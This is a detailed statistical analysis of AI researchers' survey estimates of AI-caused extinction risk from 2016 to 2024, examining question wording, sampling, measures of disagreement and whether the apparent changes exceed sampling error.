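# How far AI experts disagree about catastrophe, and whether the gap has changed since 2016

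## What the surveys ask and how spread is measured

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly asked people who build, study or forecast artificial intelligence how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the answers have varied widely. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, put the question to people who had published at leading machine-learning venues. The median answer was 10%, while a quarter of respondents answered about 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. The political writer Richard Hanania took these figures from a chart of the results, but he does not say which wording of the question it shows. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the same survey, gives a similar figure for the upper end, with 26% of respondents answering 25% or more.

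Portfolio puts the average answer at about 18%. A group in which everyone answered 18% would have the same average, but an outsider would have reason to treat the two groups very differently. Hanania says that a layperson can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field "can't agree on anything". That is a fair complaint for someone who wants one number to rely on, though the answers still have some value. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys from the start, argues in her *FAQ* on their methodology that even uncertain guesses refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

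The average answer can also stay the same while individual answers spread out or converge, so testing whether experts have come closer to agreement requires measuring the spread directly. Explaining the spread is harder. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points to a lack of data on which arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible.

### Who answers

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but did not publish the latest round until September 2026. It invites people who published at the field's main venues in the previous year. The 2016 and 2022 rounds drew on NeurIPS and ICML, and later rounds added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. For the 2024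 round, Portfolio gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The respondents are published authors, a narrower group than "AI experts". The survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Other sources draw on different groups. Forecasting tournaments recruit fewer people, often a mix of subject experts and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments), and have them forecast, argue and forecast again. Public platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a probability and revise it at any time. Specialist surveys go to people who work on AI safety or existential risk, many of whom chose that work because they already thought the danger was substantial. Pooling safety researchers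 with conference authors would therefore add the difference between the two groups to the disagreement within each.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Several of the AI Impacts questions depend on the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, also uses HLMI for machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks, a less demanding standard that machines could meet years earlier.

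In every round, AI Impacts has asked the overall-impact question, which requires respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example of the worst category. Each respondent decides where "on balance bad" ends, and one who thinks of permanent worldwide tyranny may well put it in "extremely bad".

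Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked about extinction directly. The basic question is how probable it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second version specifies human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. A third, new in 2023, adds a limit of 100 years to the basic question. Each respondent gets one version at random, while everybody gets the overall-impact question. Because the wording includes disempowerment, the answers could cover a future in which humans live on in comfort but never again control their own affairs, which a question strictly about extinction would exclude.

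Even one person with settled views should give different answers to these questions if they are taken literally. Consider a researcher who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, that it would cause extinction in 10% of cases if it did, and that no lesser AI could do so. Considering only extinction, this researcher should put 10% on "extremely bad", since that question assumes HLMI exists, and 8% on the direct question, which does not. The three versions of the direct question can also have different correct answers. The chance of catastrophe within 100 years cannot exceed the chance of catastrophe ever, and loss of control is only one way AI advances might cause extinction. When an analyst pools the three versions, as in the 26% that Portfolio reports, some of the spread may come from the wording.

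Elsewhere, "catastrophe" can mean something far smaller than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative that set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, mentions a Forecasting Research Institute question about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population. That is about 800 million people, or 800 times the MIT study's death threshold.

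Different time limits distort comparisons just as much. The MIT study stopped at 2030. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050, as summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Suppose somebody expects a 10% risk of extinction over the next century, spread evenly across the years. That implies a risk of about 2.5% over 24 years and about 0.5% over five. Three people with this same belief, each asked about a different one of these periods, would seem to disagree by up to a factor of twenty.

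Published lists of individual estimates also have this problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates for eleven well-known people, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" variously means existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Differences in definition could easily account for the smaller gaps in the middle of the list, but could not plausibly account for the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

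### Disagreement and doubt

Spread is how far apart different people's answers are. Individual uncertainty is how unsure each person is, and for a yes-or-no event it is greatest when that person gives a probability of 50%. The two are easy to confuse because both get called "uncertainty among experts". If ten people all say 50%, there is no spread, but each person is as unsure as possible. If five of them instead said 0% and the other five 100%, the spread would be as large as possible and everyone would be certain. The average is 50% in both cases, and when the average is fixed, more spread means less individual uncertainty.

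Charts of survey results often blend each expert's uncertainty with disagreement between experts. For the arrival date of HLMI, Grace and colleagues fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers and then average the curves. The averaged curve can be just as wide when respondents are confident but expect different decades as when each is unsure of the date.

A confidence interval around a survey average measures how precisely the sample estimates the average respondent's view, not how much respondents disagree. Grace and colleagues caution on their own chart that the band around the 2023 forecast is thinner than the 2022 band because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. With about four times as many respondents, as in 2023, such a band shrinks to about half its width even if people disagree as much as before.

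### Four ways to measure spread

Suppose that five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The average is 17.2% and the median is 5%.

The standard deviation starts from each answer's distance to the average. Squaring the five distances gives about 293, 263, 149, 8 and 1,830. The mean of these squares is 509, and its square root is 22.6 percentage points. Squaring gives outlying answers great weight, so the 60% answer accounts for 72% of the sum of the squares.

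The interquartile range is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the ranked list and the answer three quarters of the way up, so it leaves out the extremes. With five answers, those are the second and the fourth, here 1% and 20%, which gives a range of 19 percentage points. For the December 2024 answers in Hanania's account, it is 24 points.

A tail share is the percentage of people at or above a fixed probability. Two of the five are at or above 10%, a tail share of 40%, and one is at or above 25%, a tail share of 20%. Tail shares are easy to understand and to compare across surveys, but on their own they are a poor measure of spread. If the person at 5% moved to 10%, the share at or above 10% would rise from 40% to 60%, even though the standard deviation would fall slightly, to 22.1 points.

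Spread can also be measured in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The five answers become −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and +0.41. Their standard deviation is 2.53, which corresponds to a factor of about 12 in the odds. This scale is useful because, under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds. A discovery strong enough to move someone from 0.1% to 1% would move someone else from 1% to roughly 9%. These changes are about the same size in log-odds, but the first is less than 1 percentage point and the second is about 8.

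In a variation on this example, the lowest of the five answers rises from 0.1% to 1% and the highest from 60% to 80%, while the other three stay the same.

| Measure | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 80% | Spread has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 22.6 points | 30.1 points | grown |
| Interquartile range | 19 points | 19 points | not changed |
| Share at or above 10% | 40% | 40% | not changed |
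| Standard deviation of log-odds | 2.53 | 2.25 | shrunk |

All of these results are correct. The spread grew in percentage points but shrank in log-odds. The top answer rose by 20 percentage points and the bottom one by less than 1, while in log-odds the bottom answer rose by 2.3 and the top one by 1.0. The other two measures stayed the same because neither the middle half of the list nor the number of answers above 10% changed.

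Whether to measure spread in percentage points or log-odds depends on the purpose. Percentage points are better for deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile, because the expected loss from a disaster is proportional to its probability, which makes 60% against 20% a far bigger disagreement than 1% against 0.1%. Log-odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to bring two people into agreement. However, answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, and an analyst has to replace them with something finite. Treating 0% as 0.1% gives −6.9, while treating it as 0.01% gives −9.2, so an arbitrary decision about a few respondents can change the result. A claim that disagreement has grown or shrunk means little without a stated measure, and it is much safer when several measures show the same change.

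### New people each time, or the same people again

The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning that each round puts nearly the same questions to a new list of authors. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, describes that round as being as similar to the 2016 one as practical. Some people will have answered more than once, but the published comparisons are between groups, so they do not show whether any individual changed their mind.

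This means the spread alone can't show whether individual experts have changed their minds. If half the field says 5% and half says 20%, and everyone switches to the other number over the following year, a repeated cross-section would record no change. Measured disagreement can also grow when nobody changes their mind, if newcomers arrive with more extreme views. A change in who is invited, such as the move from two venues to six in 2023, or in who replies can have the same effect.

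A panel questions the same people more than once and can separate these cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts. On a much smaller scale, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what one audience at Harvard University answered before and after a single event. A panel avoids changes in membership only as long as people keep taking part, and its members may still be untypical. The Harvard study adapted its question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey but got very different answers. The paper attributes the difference to a self-selected audience, the different populations surveyed, an added qualification in the wording, the use of preset ranges instead of a free numerical response, and a gap of more than two years.

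Panels also differ in what happens between rounds. The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. According to IDM, this brings out genuine disagreement and limits the pressure to conform. But if the answers are closer together by the final round, that may be more because the experts read one another's reasoning than because of any new fact about AI.

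## Answers on the overall impact of human-level AI, 2016 to 2024

The overall-impact question asks respondents to divide 100% probability among five outcomes of HLMI. It is the only one of AI Impacts' questions about catastrophe that dates back to 2016. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full wording, which includes an example for the best outcome ("rapid growth in human flourishing") and for the worst (human extinction), but none for the three in between.

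It is unclear what researchers have in mind when they put probability on "extremely bad". In 2022 the median answers to the direct questions about extinction were 5% and 10%, close to the 5% median for "extremely bad". AI Impacts guessed from this that much of the probability on "extremely bad" refers to disasters on the scale of extinction. Grace was more guarded in her later *FAQ*, noting that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments and that AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues.

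### Who answered in each round

Grace and four co-authors reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2018 journal paper. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in every round. Most of the other details below come from Grace and colleagues, Grace, and Portfolio. A dash marks a figure that none of these sources gives.

| Round | Dates | Authors invited | Invitations | Response rate | Respondents | Answers to this question |
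|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | — | somewhat above 15% | 352 | — |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | NeurIPS and ICML, random half | about 4,300 | 17% | 738 | 559 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | six venues | 18,459 | 15% | 2,778 | 2,704 |
| 2024 | December | same six venues | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 after exclusions | — |

The number of invitations for 2022 is an estimate from the 738 replies and the 17% response rate. AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the eligible authors that year because it was sharing the email addresses with another survey. Using a random half should not have biased the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which offering payment brought in substantially more replies.

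Of the people who started the survey, 76% answered this question in 2022 and 97% did in 2023, when respondents could not continue without answering it. Most of the 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 had presumably quit before reaching the question, since only 73% of that year's respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023.

### The same median with a different upper end

The next table shows the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad". The 2024 row is empty because Portfolio reports 2024 results for the direct extinction question but not for this one.

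| Round | Median | Mean | 5% or more | 10% or more | 25% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | — | at least half | — | — | 3% |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | more than half | 48% | — | 9% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 58% | 38% | about 10% | — |
| 2024 | — | — | — | — | — | — |

Taken alone, the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome shows no change between 2016 and 2023. The only median other than 5% is the 2% that Grace and colleagues cite from a separate 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. That survey used a less demanding definition of HLMI.

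The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance tripled between 2016 and 2022, from 3% to 9%, which AI Impacts calls the most notable difference between the two rounds. These shares represent few people, at most 11 in 2016 and about 50 in 2022. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the increase, which is about four times its standard error (and still more than three times if only half of the 2016 respondents answered this question). Nor can the 179 people who dropped out in 2022 explain it. If all of them would have answered below 50%, the share would still have been about 7%.

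In 2022, 48% of respondents already gave a probability of 10% or more, so the median would have risen from 5% to 10% if another two or three people in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%. The perceived risk would then have appeared to double, even though almost all the answers were the same. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

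Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell by 5 percentage points and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell by 10 points, while the median again did not change. People moving from 10% to 5% cannot explain the whole fall in the mean, because if 10% of respondents had done so, the mean would have dropped by only half a point.

Fewer respondents gave answers of 10% or more in 2023 than in 2022, and the published figures show that those answers were also lower on average. In 2022, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, and about 2% gave something between 5% and 10%. Together they contributed at most 2.7 points to the mean of 14%. The other 48% therefore contributed at least 11.3 points, so their average answer was at least 23.5%. In 2023, 20% of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, which contributed at least 1 point to the mean of 9%. That leaves at most 8 points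 for the 38% who gave 10% or more, so their average was at most 21%. Rounding could close the gap between 23.5% and 21%, but only if nearly all the published figures were off in the direction that narrows it.

It is less clear whether the most alarmed group shrank. If about one respondent in ten gave 25% or more in 2023, the share giving 50% or more could still have been close to the 9% of 2022. The lower end is also uncertain. If some researchers had moved from 1% to 0.1%, the spread in log-odds would have grown without changing the median or any of the tail shares in the table. Disagreement in percentage points probably fell between 2022 and 2023, but the published shares don't show whether it rose or fell in log-odds.

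AI Impacts reports the mean answers for all five outcomes in 2022 and 2023, which show how probability shifted among them.

| Outcome | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Change in points | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | −1 | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | +3 | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | +3 | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | +1 | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | −5 | 5% |

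Respondents in 2023 expected a less extreme future, but not a much better one. The probability they gave to the two bad outcomes together fell from 31% to 27%, while the probability of the two good outcomes rose from 50% to 52%. Most of the probability that moved away from the worst outcome went to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral".

These 2023 results have not changed since AI Impacts first released them. In the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, 37.8% of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance on this question. The journal version of October 2025 has the same figure, rounded to 38%, and the same median of 5% and mean of 9%. Between the two, AI Impacts announced a new analysis of the data by Tom Adamczewski, with open code, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. His report, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts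 of AI timelines?*, is about dates, which require an analyst to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Whether the analyst uses the mean or the median curve makes a large difference to the dates. The 9% does not depend on that choice, because it is the average of the percentages people entered.

### Hope and fear in the same answer

Respondents disagreed with one another, but many were also unsure themselves whether the outcome would be good or bad. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, whom they call "net optimists", 48% still put at least 5% on "extremely bad". Among the net pessimists, 59% put at least 5% on "extremely good". AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

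More than half of the respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance still expected advanced AI to do more good than harm. These net optimists made up about 33% of all respondents (48% of 68%), while 58% of all respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The same researcher can therefore be counted both among those who see a serious risk of extinction and among those who are hopeful about AI.

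The 64% would include a respondent who put only 1% on each extreme, so it does not mean that most researchers are torn between the two. It does show that much of the apparent division in the field is individual uncertainty. If two people both spread their 100% over all five outcomes, and one puts 5% on the worst while the other puts 15%, they disagree about how likely a disaster is, but neither has ruled it out.

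Differences between kinds of researcher explain little of the spread. In 2023 the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% among both academics and people in industry, and it was the same for respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia, North America or elsewhere. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference when measured by citations. A probability of at least 5% was given by 59% of authors with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the sample.

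The journal paper also contains one much larger difference, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put more than 10% on "extremely bad", compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little or very little. That would put the first group's median above 10%, but another table gives it as 5%.

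The same table gives the first group 41% for "extremely good", and the most likely explanation is that this figure and the 71% were swapped. If the first group's figure for the worst outcome was 41%, the two groups combined would come to about 38%, which matches the result for the whole sample. People who had thought most about the subject would then be only slightly more worried than those who had hardly thought about it. Anyone citing the 71% as evidence that reflection makes researchers far more pessimistic should first check it against the raw data.

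### Why the answers fell in 2023

Grace and colleagues report the fall without settling on a cause. Random variation between samples is not enough to explain it. With 559 answers in one year and 2,704 in the next, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the share of answers at 10% or more runs from about 5 to 15 percentage points. Such a difference would be very surprising if the two groups of authors had held the same views and answered under the same conditions.

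Conditions differed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Unconcerned people may have given up in 2022 before they reached the question, leaving a more worried group behind. This could explain only part of the fall in the mean. If all 179 missing people had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would still have been 10.6%, above the 9% of 2023. If they had averaged 7%, half as much as everyone else, it would have been 12.3%. It is harder to rule out that people giving up caused the fall in the share who answered 10% or more, but they could account for all of it only if at least nine in ten of them would have answered below 10%.

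The wider set of venues could explain the fall in the mean from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues. If this group's mean had stayed at 14%, the newcomers would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. That would be a sevenfold difference between two groups of machine-learning researchers answering the same question.

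Grace and colleagues say that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, but their detailed comparison covers only predicted dates for AI milestones. For most milestones, the two groups were less than a year apart. That makes a sevenfold difference about catastrophe hard to believe, though the groups could agree about dates and still disagree about outcomes. The anonymised answers are public, so a direct check would be simple.

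The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. AI Impacts lists changes to the survey's order and flow among the main differences from 2022. Grace explains that in 2023, half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. People who have just considered limited harms may have those in mind when dividing up the 100%, and so put less on the extreme category. If so, the probability should have moved into "on balance bad", but that outcome gained only 1 point on average. The public data also allow a better test here, because AI Impacts randomized who saw the everyday risks first. A difference between the two halves on the overall-impact question would be good evidence that the earlier questions had an effect.

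Researchers may also have changed their minds. The 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and some people who had thought little about the subject in 2022 may have come to less extreme views once they considered it. But the other answers give little sign that the field was becoming less worried. Answers to the direct question about extinction were steady, and respondents expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 sample had. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

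If researchers had come to see a catastrophe as much less likely, their answers to the direct question should have fallen too. The fall therefore looks more like a result of how AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey than of a change in what the field believed, and question order is the most likely single cause. This conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations, and new venues and respondents dropping out in 2022 may have contributed smaller effects. The rise in very high answers between 2016 and 2022 is better evidence of a real change, because AI Impacts drew on the same two venues in both years and kept the questions as similar as it could, although many new authors had joined the field in those six years.

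## Answers to the direct question about extinction, 2022 to 2024

Answers to the direct extinction question barely changed between 2022 and 2023, although the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome on the overall-impact question fell by 5 percentage points. Answers to the extinction question were higher in December 2024. On the basic version of the question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about 2 percentage points.

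In the basic version of the question, the cause is "future AI advances". In the loss-of-control version, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version is the basic one with a time limit added.

The table's 2022 and 2023 results come from Grace and colleagues. Its 2024 results come from Portfolio, except for the pooled median, which comes from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. A dash marks a figure that neither news report gives.

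| Version | Round | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Basic | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Basic | 2024 | — | 18.3% | — | 10% | — |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 10% | 29 points |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |
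| 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 19.9 points |
| All three pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | 18.2% | — | 10% | — |

Disagreement was as wide in 2023 as in 2022. For the two versions of the question that AI Impacts asked in both years, the interquartile range was identical and the standard deviation changed by less than 1 percentage point. The standard deviation is larger than the mean in every row that has one, which is typical when most answers are low and a minority are very high. On the basic version in 2023, half of the respondents answered 5% or less, but the mean was above 15%.

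The mean answer to the loss-of-control version was higher than the mean answer to the basic version, by 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 points in 2023. This is illogical, because the loss-of-control version covers only some of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and the 2023 gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

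That 3.2-point gap is also larger than any change between rounds in a single version's mean. Neither version's median changed from 2022 to 2023, but someone who compared the 2022 loss-of-control median with the 2023 basic median would conclude that the perceived risk had halved.

### Which changes exceed sampling error

Two random samples of researchers will have slightly different means even if the field's views stay the same. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, measures how much a mean tends to vary by chance from sample to sample. For the basic version of the question, it was 22.1/√149, or 1.8 points, in 2022 and 23/√1,321, or 0.6 points, in 2023. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(1.8² + 0.6²), or about 1.9 points, so the actual difference of 0.5 points is well within what chance would produce.

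Portfolio does not report standard deviations or how many people answered the basic version in 2024. The same calculation for that year, below, therefore assumes that half of the respondents got the basic version, as in 2023, which would be about 745 of the 1,489 answers. It also assumes that the standard deviation was still 23 points.

Grace and colleagues do not report a pooled mean for 2023, so the pooled comparison uses the average of the three 2023 means, weighted by their numbers of answers. This gives 16.6%, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points. The calculation assumes the same standard deviation for 2024.

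| Comparison | Change in mean | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 2022 to 2023 | +0.5 points | 1.9 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| Loss of control, 2022 to 2023 | −1.1 points | 2.3 | −5.6 to +3.4 |
| Basic, 2023 to 2024 | +2.1 points | 1.1 | 0.0 to +4.2 |
| All three pooled, 2023 to 2024 | +1.6 points | 0.8 | +0.1 to +3.1 |

Neither change between 2022 and 2023 exceeds sampling error, and both changes between 2023 and 2024 exceed it only slightly. If the field's views had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The result for the basic version of the question would have failed the usual 95% test if the 2024 standard deviation had been 24 points instead of 23. The pooled result is slightly more robust, but it is not independent confirmation because it includes the same answers to the basic version.

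From 2022 to 2024, the mean for the basic version rose by 2.6 points. This is a bigger change than the one since 2023, but weaker evidence, because only 149 people answered this version in 2022. The standard error is about 2 points, so the change could easily be due to chance.

Answers on overall impact fell in 2023, and answers to the direct question may also have fallen slightly, by too little for the small 2022 samples to reveal. A fall of 5 points is not plausible. Combining the changes on the basic and loss-of-control versions, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 2.7. New wording cannot have hidden a fall either, because AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to those of 2022.

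The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% is somewhat better evidence of a rise in 2024. Portfolio reports 51% for the three versions together. For 2023, Grace and colleagues give only a range across the versions, from 41.2% to 51.4%, but the medians narrow down the pooled figure. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%. Of the remaining two, one had 41.2% and the other must have had less than 50%, because its median was 5%. The pooled share for 2023 was therefore between about 44% and 48%.

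The increase to 51% in 2024 was thus about 3 to 7 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Chance could explain an increase of 3 points, but 7 points would be more than four times the standard error and would leave little doubt that the 2024 respondents were more worried about extinction than those of 2023. The published medians and ranges don't show where between 3 and 7 points the increase falls.

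Other answers give mixed evidence that the field became more worried. According to Portfolio, the 2024 respondents expected HLMI in 2042, while the 2023 sample had expected it in 2047. The share who would be most optimistic if AI progress were "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But the share who preferred any kind of slowdown stayed at about a third, and concern about more ordinary harms fell slightly. The share with substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83% for the spread of false information and from 79% to 77% for manipulation of public opinion.

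In the same list of concerns, 46% of the 2024 respondents gave one of those two ratings to powerful AI with badly set goals. This is far below the figure for false information, even though about half the sample gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The two results are compatible because people can rate a harm as very concerning either because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and false information is already common.

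Even if the rise is not due to chance, individual researchers may not have changed their minds. The response rate was lower in 2024, so a different mix of people may have answered.

### Why the median doubled

The median moved much more than the mean because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, a pattern called heaping. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so a median of 5% stays at 5% until enough answers have risen, and then it jumps to 10%.

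In an invented sample of 100 people, 28 answer 1%, 26 answer 5%, 18 answer 10%, 12 answer 20% and the other 16 average 65%. The mean is 16.2%, the median is 5% and the interquartile range is 19 percentage points, all matching the real results for the basic version in 2023. If five people switched from 5% to 10%, the median would double to 10%, because 51 of the 100 answers would then be at or above 10%, but the mean would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

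If instead the five stay at 5% and four of the people at 20% switch to 65%, the mean rises by 1.8 points and the median doesn't change. If both changes happen, the median doubles and the mean rises by 2.05 points, almost exactly as in the real answers between 2023 and 2024. Nine people in a hundred have then changed their answers, only four of them by a large amount.

The real sample probably also had more very high answers in 2024 than in 2023. If the only difference had been more people answering 10% and fewer answering 5%, the share answering 10% would have had to rise by 42 percentage points to raise the mean by 2.1 points. But the share answering 10% or more rose by no more than about 7 points.

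High answers account for much of the mean. Hanania reports second-hand that the quartiles for 2024 were 1%, 10% and 25%, which is consistent with the pooled figures in Portfolio. If those quartiles describe the pooled answers, the 26% of respondents who answered 25% or more contributed at least 9.3 points of the 18.2% mean, or just over half, and their average answer was between about 36% and 59%. The other respondents contributed at most 8.9 points: 0.25 from the lowest quarter, 2.4 from the next 24%, who all answered below 10%, and 6.25 from the 25% who answered at least 10% but less than 25%.

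Neither the mean nor the median describes a typical view very well, because the mean depends heavily on the answers of the most worried quarter of respondents and the median depends on a few answers near the middle of the ranked list.

Because answers also heap on round numbers, the share of respondents who gave 10% or higher can be much larger than the share who gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues write that up to 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, but their chart of the same results refers to a probability of "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because if 51.4% had answered more than 10% on the loss-of-control version, its median would have been above 10%, and it was exactly 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart write "at least a 10% chance" in the abstract of the journal version.

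### Whether the middle half spread out in 2024

Grace and colleagues report the width of the interquartile range but not its ends, which are needed to calculate log-odds. The ends are fairly easy to infer because answers cluster at round numbers. A width of 19 points around a median of 5% almost certainly means a range of 1% to 20%, and 29 points around a median of 10% means 1% to 30%. For the 100-year version of the question, the width is 19.9 points, so the range must be 0.1% to 20%.

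| Version and round | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Width in points | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 2022 and 2023 | 1% | 20% | 19 | 3.2 |
| Loss of control, 2022 and 2023 | 1% | 30% | 29 | 3.7 |
| 100 years, 2023 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.5 |
| Version not stated, 2024 | 1% | 25% | 24 | 3.5 |

People disagreed about as much on the 100-year version as on the basic one when measured in percentage points, but far more in log-odds. This is because a quarter of the answers to the 100-year version were 0.1% or less, and 0.1% is far from 1% in log-odds. Differences among low answers are hard to see on an ordinary chart, where half of the 2023 answers to the basic version would fall in the lowest twentieth of the axis. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares those 1,321 answers with 241 language models' answers to the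 same question and plots both groups on a logarithmic scale.

At face value, the interquartile range widened between the basic version of 2023 and December 2024, by 5 percentage points (about a quarter) and by 0.3 in log-odds (about a tenth). The odds at the upper quartile were about 25 times those at the lower quartile in 2023 and 33 times in 2024.

This is weak evidence that researchers' views moved apart. If Hanania's chart combines all three versions, it should not be compared with the basic version from 2023. The loss-of-control version pulled up the upper quartile of the pooled 2023 answers, which could have been between 20% and 30%. If that quartile was already 25%, the middle half of the answers did not spread out.

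The upper quartile of 25% is as sensitive to small changes in the answers as the median is. Only 26% of the pooled answers in 2024 were 25% or higher, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. If two respondents in every hundred had answered 20% instead of 25%, and another three had answered 5% instead of 10%, the quartiles would have been about 1%, 5% and 20%, the same as for the basic version in 2023.

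The apparent widening in log-odds depends just as much on the lower quartile, which was read off a chart as 1% and could be slightly higher or lower. If it was above about 1.3%, the interquartile range in log-odds was narrower in 2024 than for the basic version of the question in 2023, though wider in percentage points.

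## Tests of wording, rounding and who responds

The 2024 answers to the extinction question differed so little from the 2023 answers that a small change in who responded could explain the difference. Question wording and answer format can also shift the average or the spread.

### Three wordings, one kind of answer

AI Impacts assigned the three versions of the extinction question at random, so comparing them shows how much of the spread comes from their wording. In 2023 the mean ranged from 14.4% for the 100-year version to 19.4% for the loss-of-control version. The differences between the three means account for only about 0.6% of the variance of the pooled answers (the square of their standard deviation), so nearly all the disagreement is between people who answered the same version. Without those differences, the standard deviation would fall from 23.7 to 23.6 percentage points.

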